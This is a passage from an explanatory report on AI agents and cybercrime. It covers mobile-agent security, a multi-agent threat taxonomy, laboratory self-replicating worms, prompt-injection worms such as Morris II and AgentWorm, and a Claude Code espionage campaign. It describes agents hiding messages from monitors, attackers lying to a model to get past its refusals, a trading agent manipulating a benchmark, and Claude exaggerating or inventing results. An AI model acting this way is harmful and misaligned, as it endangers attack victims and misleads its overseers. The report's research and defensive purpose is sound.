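The best evidence for this view comes from criminals' own discussions. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed hacking. Criminals mostly used it for ordinary programming and for schemes that already relied on volume, such as fake social media accounts and websites filled with low-quality text to attract advertising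 money. The researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run botnets.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of programming skill did not hold most of these criminals back. They could already rent attack services or copy ready-made scripts, and beginners found these more useful than AI programming tools. From January 2026 many forum members took up AI for programming, but some then complained that they couldn't make money from what they built. Agents were used mainly for routine administration and running fake accounts.

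Automating conversations may also become less profitable once every fraudster can do it. Some forum members who ran romance scams reported that people had become more suspicious of automated messages, and that potential victims were talking to companion chatbots instead. In Herley's model, these changes lower d, the share of people who will pay, which may cancel out some of the benefit of a lower attack cost, C.

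The study covered forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about state hackers, closed criminal groups or people who keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues expected a major breakthrough to lead to tools and services for sale on the forums, but had found none by mid-2026. This is good evidence about ordinary online crime, but a small group with an effective agent would have little reason to advertise it.

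Faster versions of familiar attacks can still do more damage if defenders do not speed up too. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the company's annual study of security breaches, reports that criminals using AI have cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Organisations usually take weeks to install a patch.

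### The same weak points

Agents still need a way into a system, and most of the weaknesses they can use are long-standing ones. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws the most common starting point, ahead of stolen logins, for the first time in the study's 19 years. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so slow patching was already a serious problem before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

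Weak passwords last even longer. Help Net Security reports that at the outside suppliers Verizon examined, fixing half of the weak passwords and incorrectly set permissions took nearly eight months. An agent can exploit these without finding a new flaw, as Guan and colleagues' worm did when it reused logins.

People also remain vulnerable to persuasion. Verizon found that fraudulent texts and phone calls succeeded 40% more often than email phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Criminals were already succeeding with these methods when people wrote the texts and made the calls, and a program that can answer replies lets them attempt many more conversations at once.

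## What attacks could agents mount on an open system?

Agents can cheat or disrupt other agents, the computers they run on, and people. Researchers began listing these attacks in the 1990s, when many expected agents to move between computers. A mobile agent is a program that can stop partway through a task, move to another computer with its data, and carry on there. *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996) gives one reason to build one: for a specialised search of a very large database, it may be more efficient to send the program to the database than the data to the program. A mobile shopping agent would visit one shop's server after another and return with the best price.

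### Four directions of attack

Researchers call a computer that runs visiting agents a platform. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorted the threats by attacker and target.

An agent can attack the platform it is visiting. It might use so much processor time that the platform can't serve anyone else, or pose as another agent to reach files that its own owner has no right to see. The platform is exposed because it runs code that strangers wrote and its operators have not reviewed. A programming error in a well-meant agent can do the same damage.

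An agent can also attack another agent. It can pose as a well-known shop and ask a buyer's agent for card details, costing the buyer money and damaging the real shop's reputation. It can deny having agreed to a sale. It can also keep another agent busy with a pointless conversation, and if the platform charges for processor time, the victim's owner pays for it.

A platform can attack the agents that visit it. The platform's owner could change an agent's order to sell shares into an order to buy them, or delay the order until the price has moved. Encrypting an agent's messages doesn't hide whom it contacts. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that an agent's contact with a travel agency reveals that the agent's owner will soon be away from home, which a burglar could exploit.

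Finally, outsiders can attack a platform or the traffic between platforms. Someone who intercepts an order to buy could resend it several times, so that the owner buys far more than intended. Outsiders also include agents that attack a platform remotely.

### The malicious host problem

Most of these attacks already had counterparts on ordinary networks, and existing defences could be adapted to protect platforms. Protecting the agent was much harder. A computer has to read a program's instructions to run them, so whoever controls the computer can also read and change the program. This is called the malicious host problem. In *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle wrote that it appeared to be the hardest security problem facing mobile agents. If a shopping agent carries the highest price its owner will pay, any shop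 it visits can read that price and charge it. The agent also can't safely carry the secret key it needs to sign a contract, because the shop could copy the key and sign other contracts with it.

An agent's programmer can sign its code digitally so that the next platform can check that nobody has altered it. But the signature doesn't cover the prices the agent collects as it travels. One remedy was for each shop to sign its own quote and link it cryptographically to all the earlier ones, so that a later shop could not change a rival's price without leaving evidence. Another was to send several copies of the agent by different routes and compare the results. These methods mostly detect tampering after it has happened, and running extra copies uses more resources.

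In 1998 Sander and Tschudin proposed computing with encrypted functions, a way for a host to run a program without understanding it. Jansen and Karygiannis explain it with an example in which Alex has a secret formula and Barb has a number to put into it. Alex wants the answer without showing Barb the formula.

Suppose the formula is 3x + 5. Alex encrypts the 3 and the 5 using a method that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and sends them to Barb inside his agent. Barb's computer multiplies the encrypted 3 by her x and adds the encrypted 5, without learning either number. If x is 4, the result is an encrypted 17, which only Alex can decrypt. With a suitable formula, an agent could sign a document on Barb's computer without revealing the signing key.

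The proposal showed that hosts do not always have to see what they are running. But it worked only for formulas built from addition and multiplication, and nobody then knew how to encrypt an arbitrary program this way. Encryption also can't make Barb run the agent, or stop her from running it repeatedly with different numbers to see the results. Later methods can handle far more kinds of calculation, but Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, say it is still unclear how to apply them to AI agents, which exchange free-form text and use outside tools.

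Anyone who runs a hostile agent on a hosting company's servers has the same problem, because the company can usually read any unencrypted instructions and notes stored there.

### Why few people used mobile agents

Jansen and Karygiannis called security one of the main obstacles to the spread of mobile agents. They suggested dividing the work so that a travelling agent only compared prices, while a second agent stayed on a trusted computer and made the purchase. Losing the travelling agent would then matter little, because it could not spend money. But each precaution made mobile agents slower or less useful, and some removed the reason for having them travel.

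In 2008, Fragkakis and Alexandris compared four mobile agent systems then in use in *Threats to the Trust Model of Mobile Agent Platforms*. They found that none yet supported practical operation between parties without a common security administration. Aglets, which IBM designed for use over the internet, relied on a secret key shared by every machine in a group. Havana, a shopping system, was open only to retailers that had signed a business contract. A retailer's server could still tamper with a visiting agent, but the agent sent its results to a central gateway after each stop, so later changes could be detected and the retailer could lose its contract.

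Fragkakis and Alexandris thought the lack of a standard security model might be holding back adoption. That is plausible, but their comparison of four systems can't show how much security mattered relative to cost or lack of demand. NIST withdrew its report in 2018 because computing had become far more complex than the systems the report described.

Today's AI agents usually stay on their operators' or providers' computers and contact shops over the internet. The shop can no longer read the agent's program, so this form of the malicious host problem largely disappears. But the agent still reads the shop's web page, which may contain false claims or planted instructions.

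### Attacks in a crowd of strangers

Agents on an open network must often work with strangers. Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues point out in *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration* that any of these partners may corrupt the group's work. In their example, a swarm of robots explores new terrain. If the robots build a shared map, a single malicious robot can add false obstacles that every other robot will steer around.

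Attackers can also poison any data that agents share, such as a common memory, a list of prices or a set of documents that they all search. This affects agents that never deal with the attacker, and they may go on using the false entries long after the attacker has left.

Other attacks take resources from the group. Some agents benefit from joint work without doing their part, for instance by using a model that many parties train together while holding back their own data. Others make constant requests. One such agent is a nuisance, but thousands can put a service out of action, as botnets have done for years. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that this can happen unintentionally, because an agent in charge of many others might send them all to the same service in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

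Groups of agents can also get around limits that work against a single agent. Suppose a company lets each outside agent see only a small part of its customer records. Several agents with the same owner can each read a different part and then combine them, without any agent exceeding its permissions.

False information is hard to stop with identity checks alone. An agent can prove who it is, follow every platform rule and still lie about what it is selling. Jansen and Karygiannis saw little chance of preventing this if the agent did not value its reputation. Collusion makes lies more convincing. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to repeated claims and tend to treat connected sources as independent. If ten agents recommend the same investment, a buyer may count ten opinions even though one person runs them all. Creating many false identities for such a purpose is called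 a Sybil attack.

### When does misconduct pay?

A self-interested agent has no reason to attack unless it gains by it. Early research on groups of agents often assumed they would cooperate. By 2000 that assumption was already risky, because more and more money was moving over the internet. Winoto and Tang (2008), in *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, instead borrowed from the economics of crime and looked for ways to make misconduct unprofitable. They accepted that people would sometimes have to intervene, but expected automatic mechanisms such as reputation systems to work better in the end.

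The basic model appears in an earlier paper. Winoto (2002), in *An Agent-Based Simulation on the Market for Offenses*, gives breaking a contract and sending misleading information as examples of agent "crimes". An agent commits one if

(1 − p)U₁ + pU₂ > L + T

Here p is the chance of punishment, U₁ is what the agent gains if it escapes punishment, and U₂ is what it is left with if it is punished. L is the gain from behaving honestly, and T is the agent's reluctance to offend, expressed as an amount of money. A person's reluctance might come from conscience, and an AI agent's from training or from rules in its instructions.

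An agent might sell second-hand cameras, making $120 if it describes a camera honestly and $200 if it hides a fault, but ending up with a $100 loss if the buyer proves the deception. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating earns 200 − 300p dollars on average. An agent with no reluctance to cheat does better by fraud whenever p is below about 27%. If its reluctance is equivalent to a $50 loss, fraud is worthwhile only when p is below 10%.

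Winoto then simulated a society of 2,000 agents. Half were always honest, and the other 1,000 chose between honest work and crime in each round. A successful crime paid $2,000 and a failed one left the agent with $500, while honest work paid these agents between $1,000 and $3,000. The enforcement budget was fixed and, under the formula used, was enough to punish 100 offenders a round, so every offender was punished if there were 100 or fewer, but only one in ten if all 1,000 agents offended.

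Crime therefore became safer as more agents took part. The tipping point was about 166 offenders, where the chance of punishment was roughly 60%. When the simulation started there, with the same rules and budget each time, some runs ended with hardly any crime and others with nearly all of the 1,000 potential offenders committing it.

The result changed in a version where 90% of the potential offenders guessed their chance of punishment instead of knowing it. If the initial punishment rate was above 74%, crime fell almost to zero, and if it was below 43%, nearly all of them offended. Between those rates, crime settled at a moderate level. A market operator who raised the rate from 50% to 60% might therefore see little improvement and wrongly conclude that punishment doesn't work.

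Winoto thought the model might suit software better than people, since programmers could build agents to maximise their rewards. It suits AI agents less well, because a language model's choices are partly random, and it may ignore a penalty or not know about it. Winoto's model is more useful for predicting what operators will do, because they can see which behaviour makes money and adjust their agents. But a penalty works only if it reaches the operator, who may be able to abandon a punished agent and start another under a new name.

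Some evidence suggests that a profit motive alone can lead software to cheat. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work by Shearer and others, who trained a trading agent by trial and error to maximise profit. It learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders relied on. Wang and Wellman found that a known form of market manipulation could be adapted to evade improved detectors, but then worked less well. Detection had therefore reduced the gain from cheating, U₁ in the formula, even when it failed to catch the cheat.

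### What the 2025 taxonomy adds

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt et al., revised 2026) lists ten classes of threat. The table pairs each with the nearest threat from the 1999 report.

| Class | What can happen | Nearest threat from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private details leak as agents summarise and pass on information | A platform reads a visiting agent's data |
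| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages or stolen data in ordinary-looking text | Two dishonest platforms work together |
| Exploitation | An agent takes more from shared work than it contributes | An agent uses too much processor time |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or pool small pieces of information | An agent floods another with messages |
| Heterogeneous attacks | Someone divides a harmful task between models with different abilities and safeguards | None |
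| Oversight attacks | An agent deceives or disables the system that monitors it | A platform tampers with activity records |
| Cascade attacks | A fault, falsehood or intrusion passes from agent to agent | One platform's failure stops every agent that relies on it |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents that each pursue their own interests damage something they all need | None |
| Physical attacks | A compromised robot misleads a whole fleet | An unauthorised agent gives orders to factory machines |
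| Sociotechnical threats | Groups of agents manipulate people or overload them with information | An agent poses as a trusted seller |

Many of the older threats reappear on a larger scale. The main addition is harm that comes from the way agents interact, which inspecting each agent separately would miss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state the general principle that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

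Suppose a company's personnel agent is allowed to read medical records and its calendar agent is not. The personnel agent asks the calendar agent to keep every Tuesday afternoon free for one employee for twelve weeks, with travel time to a cancer clinic. Neither agent has opened a forbidden file, but the request has disclosed the illness to the calendar agent and everyone who can read the calendar. Checking either agent's permissions would not reveal the leak.

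An attacker can exploit the same gap on purpose. Jones and colleagues, whose experiment the taxonomy cites, combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that lacked such safeguards. The pair produced code with security holes in 43% of attempts, while either model alone did so in less than 3%. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages may be very different today. But the experiment shows why testing a model on its own can't establish that it is safe to release.

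Agents may be able to collude without being detected, even by someone who reads every message. Motwani and colleagues found that language models could hide information in small choices of wording while an equally capable model monitored them, and that larger models did it better. In theory, some methods of hiding messages leave no statistical trace.

An obvious countermeasure to hidden messages is to have another program reword everything the agents send, but this can damage honest work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a small test on a team of agents that wrote simple computer games. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts without rewording, but in only three or four with it, depending on the method. Rewording also left some opportunities for hidden messages.

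One safeguard can also weaken another. Several proposals for governing AI agents would give them cryptographic keys to prove their identity. Colluding agents could use the same keys to confirm that a hidden message came from a partner, which would make it harder for investigators to trick them with fake messages.

The evidence for the threats in this taxonomy is uneven. Floods of traffic from many machines are an everyday problem, but the evidence for secret collusion comes from experiments and mathematics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately included threats that the design of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice, so an attack's place on the list does not show how likely it is.

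Some harms do not need an attacker. In a small experiment that the taxonomy describes, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour. At first, a model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions from the articles, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%. Newer models would probably lose less information, but a chain of agents that rely on each other's summaries can still turn small errors into large ones.

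Automated decisions in financial markets can quickly reinforce each other. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances. Those programs were far less flexible than AI agents and affected each other mainly through prices and trades. AI agents also exchange text, so one agent can pass a false claim or a hostile instruction directly to another.

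## Can AI agents spread by themselves?

An AI agent could spread in two ways. It could break into another machine and install a copy of itself there, as a worm does, or it could send out text that makes other people's agents pass it on. Researchers have made both work in laboratories, but mostly against easy targets, and someone always started the process deliberately.

### Copying without a break-in

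To spread between machines, an agent has to get into a new machine, install a working copy of itself there, and leave that copy able to do the same. Early tests examined these steps separately. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven leading models a series of individual tasks. The models dealt well with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies of themselves on the rented machines and keep their access. No model could do every task, and AISI cautioned that even a model that could might fail to combine them.

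Xudong Pan's team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-copying from start to finish. The team disagreed with Google and OpenAI, which had concluded from tests of their own earlier models that self-replicating AI was still far off. Pan's team gave an agent direct access to a second machine, so it did not have to break in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of Pan's trials. Pan thinks the experiments justify assessing the risk before people deploy more autonomous agents, though he does not think the results prove that models will soon multiply out of control.

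### Adding the break-in

Air and colleagues at Palisade made the agent find its own way into another computer. Each run used two simulated computers on an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other ran a website that the researchers had built with a single, simple security flaw. They told the agent to break in and install a full copy of a model and its harness, then did not intervene. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

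The table gives the results for the first target. The number before the B in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
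| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen results show a model replicating itself. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of their Claude and GPT models, so agents using those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it could break in and set up another company's model.

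Palisade's headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Including them lowers Qwen3.5-122B's rate from 19% to 7%. But someone determined to release a worm could keep trying, or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse, so the higher figure is the better measure of that threat.

The models rarely had trouble breaking in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse and produced 29 working copies. Nearly all of the improvement was in installing the copies. The targets were so easy to break into that the test could show little progress in hacking.

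Air and colleagues had the open-weight models hand the copying to a second agent, because one agent doing both the takeover and the copying could run out of space in the model's context window. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of them the second agent never started. The researchers think a better harness could prevent some of these failures without changing the model.

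AI companies once treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has since removed it from the thresholds for one of its higher safety levels, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Can the copies make copies?

A worm keeps spreading only if its copies can also spread. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it as the attacker in the next round, against a website with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If each copy had only one try, a complete chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), but a real worm could try again after each failure.

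In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new round. In others, the agent launched the next attack from the machine it had just captured. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs, and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

The longest unbroken chain ran across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy captured the Indian one. Each website had a different flaw, and the prompt described none of them. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

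However, the researchers had set up each machine so that it could find the next one, and no agent had to search for a victim. A single chain also can't show how often the process would work outside a simulated network.

### A worm among 33 machines

Guan and colleagues left more of the searching to their worm, which started with no information about the network's layout or each machine's weaknesses. The isolated network had 33 virtual machines that imitated the servers, workstations and smart devices of an ordinary company. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of about 23 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on about 20 (62%). In two runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

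It managed this even though only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The most common mistake was writing faulty code for a sound approach. But the copies could keep trying, and three attempts would be enough 82% of the time if each had an independent 44% chance of success. In practice, some machines were much harder to take over than others, and the copies usually failed to take over a few of them within the week.

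The researchers' harness helped the model a great deal. It supplied technical information when the model needed it and included ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model made too many errors when copying it unaided. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. On three extra machines with newly published flaws, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The experiment therefore shows what a modest open-weight model can do inside an expertly built harness. A criminal could download a similar model but would have to build the harness, since Guan and colleagues have kept theirs private.

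Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that the worm was especially dangerous because it shared captured processors with weaker devices. In the main runs, however, a shared pool of processors ran the model for every copy of the worm, because the researchers had only 30 suitable ones. They tested separately whether victims' machines could supply the processing power. The worm had to install the model on a captured machine with its own processor and then start a copy of itself there, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues accept that a real worm might spread more slowly at first than theirs did, because it could begin with a single machine able to run the model.

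The number of infected machines rose at a steady rate and then levelled off, whereas the epidemic model predicts that growth speeds up at first. Only 33 machines were available, and some were very hard to enter, so the curve is a poor guide to what would happen on a large network.

To keep the worm from escaping, Guan and colleagues put four layers of controls outside the virtual machines, because they assumed it could change anything inside them. For the same reason, they checked each machine directly for infection instead of relying on the worm's own records. The worm did rewrite its own code several times after failing to attack a machine or copy itself. They told several Canadian government bodies about the results before publishing, and left details of the harness out of the paper. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American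 that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

### Could household devices carry a worm?

The models in the Palisade and Toronto experiments ran on expensive processors that most machines lack. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at cheap household devices instead. It combined several tests, none of which covered the whole process with a small model.

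In one test, the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it, though extremely slowly. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The researchers had bought and connected the boxes themselves, so this part of the study involved no break-in and no spread.

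The researchers tested spread on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. A worm started on one of them and had to reach the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Saxton reports that the researchers described these results as an upper limit because the machines did not ask for a password. GLM-5.2 is also too large to run on the household devices being imitated. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, points out that the researchers did not show any model both capable enough to spread and small enough to run on such hardware.

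Smaller models came close on some of the separate tasks. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Nolan reports that small models also did better at this set-up work when earlier copies left them notes, with their success rate rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. But models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still made mistakes when they had to do all the tasks in order.

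Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small models that can spread on real devices may follow soon after. The first prediction extends a measured trend, but the second is less certain because a model that matches GLM-5.2 in a simplified test would still have to get into secured devices.

Memory is another limit. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's TV boxes. Given three devices to control, the model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. One informal test of a very small model proves little about larger ones. However, larger models also need more memory. A 9-billion-parameter model, compressed to the same 4 bits per parameter, would need at least 4.5 gigabytes, too much for one box. Splitting it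 between several boxes, as Anthropic did with Gemma, would require constant communication between them, which Arntz notes could make an outbreak easier to detect.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of devices infected by a worm of this kind would take days to double, far longer than for Code Red. They also think the worm would be hard to remove, because its copies would not depend on a central computer that someone could switch off.

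### Worms made of text

A worm that targets AI agents can use its victims' models instead of carrying its own. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. It was a hostile message that AI email assistants copied into the emails they sent, which spread it to other people's assistants. The message could also make the assistants leak private data or send spam.

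IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that the demonstration took place in a controlled environment and did not involve a publicly available email assistant. The infection was also temporary, since an assistant stored no lasting instruction to spread the message and passed it on only while its software kept retrieving the hostile email.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that gets an OpenClaw agent to write the worm's text into the agent's instruction files, so the infection survives a restart. The agent then carries out a task for the attacker and passes the text to other agents it meets in shared chat channels. An attacker can start the process with a single message, without a password or access to the victim's computer.

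The researchers tested the attack on a private network of agents running the unmodified OpenClaw software. They ran 2,250 trials, combining three routes of infection, three harmful tasks and five language models, and the attack succeeded in 63% of the trials. It worked best when the infection arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. That route succeeded 82% of the time and got past the safety training of all five models. Some models were much better than others at blocking the harmful tasks.

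If an infected agent exposed two others and each had a 63% chance of catching the worm, it would infect 1.26 agents on average. The infection would then grow until people cleaned agents faster than the worm infected them, or until it ran out of new agents to infect. But the longest chains in the experiment covered only five hops, and the worm weakened along them mainly because the models changed its wording when they passed it on. Losing meaning through repeated rewriting is a problem for honest groups of agents, but here it gave some protection.

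Zhang and colleagues attribute the worm's success to the default behaviour of agent frameworks. Unless the owner changes the settings, OpenClaw runs whatever tools the model calls, without a second check. It loads the instruction files at the start of every session without verifying who last changed them. Add-ons run with all of the agent's permissions, and the marketplace's only check before publishing them is an automated malware scan.

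OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, which stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests, but owners have to turn it on. None of the publicly available configurations the researchers examined had enabled the controls that could break the cycle of infection. They want frameworks to build this protection into their design. An adapted version of the worm also infected agents on another framework, Hermes Agent, at a similar rate.

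AgentWorm needed less artificial help than the worms that spread between machines. It attacked software that tens of thousands of people use, with settings like the ones they choose. But the private network had no owners using their agents day to day, some of whom might notice that their agents were sending strange messages or had acquired new instructions.

### How artificial were the tests?

Each experiment left out some part of a real outbreak, as the table shows.

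| Experiment | What the software did | What the researchers provided |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan | Copied a model to a second machine and started it | Access to the second machine |
| Palisade | Broke in and installed a working copy, sometimes several times in a row | The location of each target, a simple flaw in each, and suitable processors |
| Toronto | Explored a network, broke in and started copies | A flaw on every machine, copying tools and, in the main runs, processors for the model |
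| Anthropic | Spread between simulated devices and, separately, ran a model on real ones | Simulated devices without passwords, and real ones already connected |
| Morris II | Passed a hostile message between email assistants | A simplified email system |
| AgentWorm | Infected agents, survived restarts and passed itself on | A private network of agents that shared chat channels |

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their websites were easier to attack than most real ones. The sites had no layers of defence and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues chose kinds of weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit, so the individual problems were realistic, but no real company has one on every machine. If only one machine in twenty had a weakness that the worm could use, the worm would spend most of its time on machines it could not enter.

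A worm like Palisade's would also have to find machines with processors powerful enough to run its model. Few internet-facing servers have them, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle to an outbreak. The smaller Qwen models they used need only one processor of a type that rents for $1–2 an hour, and the number of suitable machines will grow as models become more efficient.

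None of the worms that spread between machines had to get past an active defender. Air and colleagues respond that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. A seven-day run of the Toronto experiment would fit within that time. But the Mandiant figure is a median for intrusions of all kinds, and a worm that keeps processors busy and sends a stream of requests to a model might attract attention much sooner. Only a test with working defences could show whether the worm's speed matters more than its conspicuousness.

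Moving large files is a serious problem for an agent that has to bring a large model with it, but not all designs require this. In the Toronto design, weak machines did not need the model file, and AgentWorm carries only text. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from a public library instead of bringing it along, so defenders would have to watch for unexpected downloads as well as transfers between their own machines. This is hardest at companies that work with AI, which have the most suitable processors and also move large models every day.

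Some critics also object that the researchers told the agents to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, made this point about the Anthropic study, which he called "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that he also complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs. He is right that the study did not produce a small model that could spread from device to device, as the researchers acknowledged. But a criminal would also tell an agent to spread and write software to launch it. The instructions matter more for whether an agent would start copying itself on its own initiative, which these experiments did not test.

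There is much less evidence that agents would try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even though the models' success rate in its tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. When another group gave models control of a server cluster and put the models under operational pressure, more than half tried to replicate. That result is hard to interpret, because starting extra copies of a program is also a normal way to handle heavy demand. A commercial model acting alone would also have to get its own parameters out of its developer's data centre, whereas someone releasing a worm can start with an open-weight model. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whom Arntz cites, thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than rogue AI systems.

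## Are criminals and states already releasing autonomous agents?

Criminals and government-backed hackers already use AI agents to break into real organisations. The agents do much of the work, but in most publicly reported cases people chose the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, and outsiders can check little of it.

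### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of the targets. Over ten days the company closed the group's accounts, and it notified victims and the authorities.

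Several copies of Claude worked at once, looking for weaknesses, trying stolen logins and sorting the data they found. People picked each target and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers had lied to it about who they were and why they wanted the work done.

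Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity but did not publish the calculation. The share depends heavily on what one counts. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which puts the human share of the time between 1% and 14%. The human share is 100% if one counts only decisions to go ahead with an attack.

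Anthropic also argues that the model's pace, at times several operations a second, proves that it was acting autonomously. The pace does show that nobody was typing each request, but it is weak evidence of how much judgement the model exercised, because ordinary scanning programs are just as fast.

Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could use to search their own records for the same attackers. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, lists the campaign. It describes the group more cautiously than Anthropic does, as having a "likely" link to China. MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it is not independent confirmation.

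The most convincing part of Anthropic's account is its admission that Claude, its own model, often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Measuring "uplift"

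Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It introduced a measure called uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. For example, a thief who used to rob one company a month and now robs ten has gained in scale.

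One case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate took about 34 hours to extract more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work much like passwords, belonging to over 40 organisations. Anthropic says "AI agents performed nearly all of the work." In other break-ins, affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

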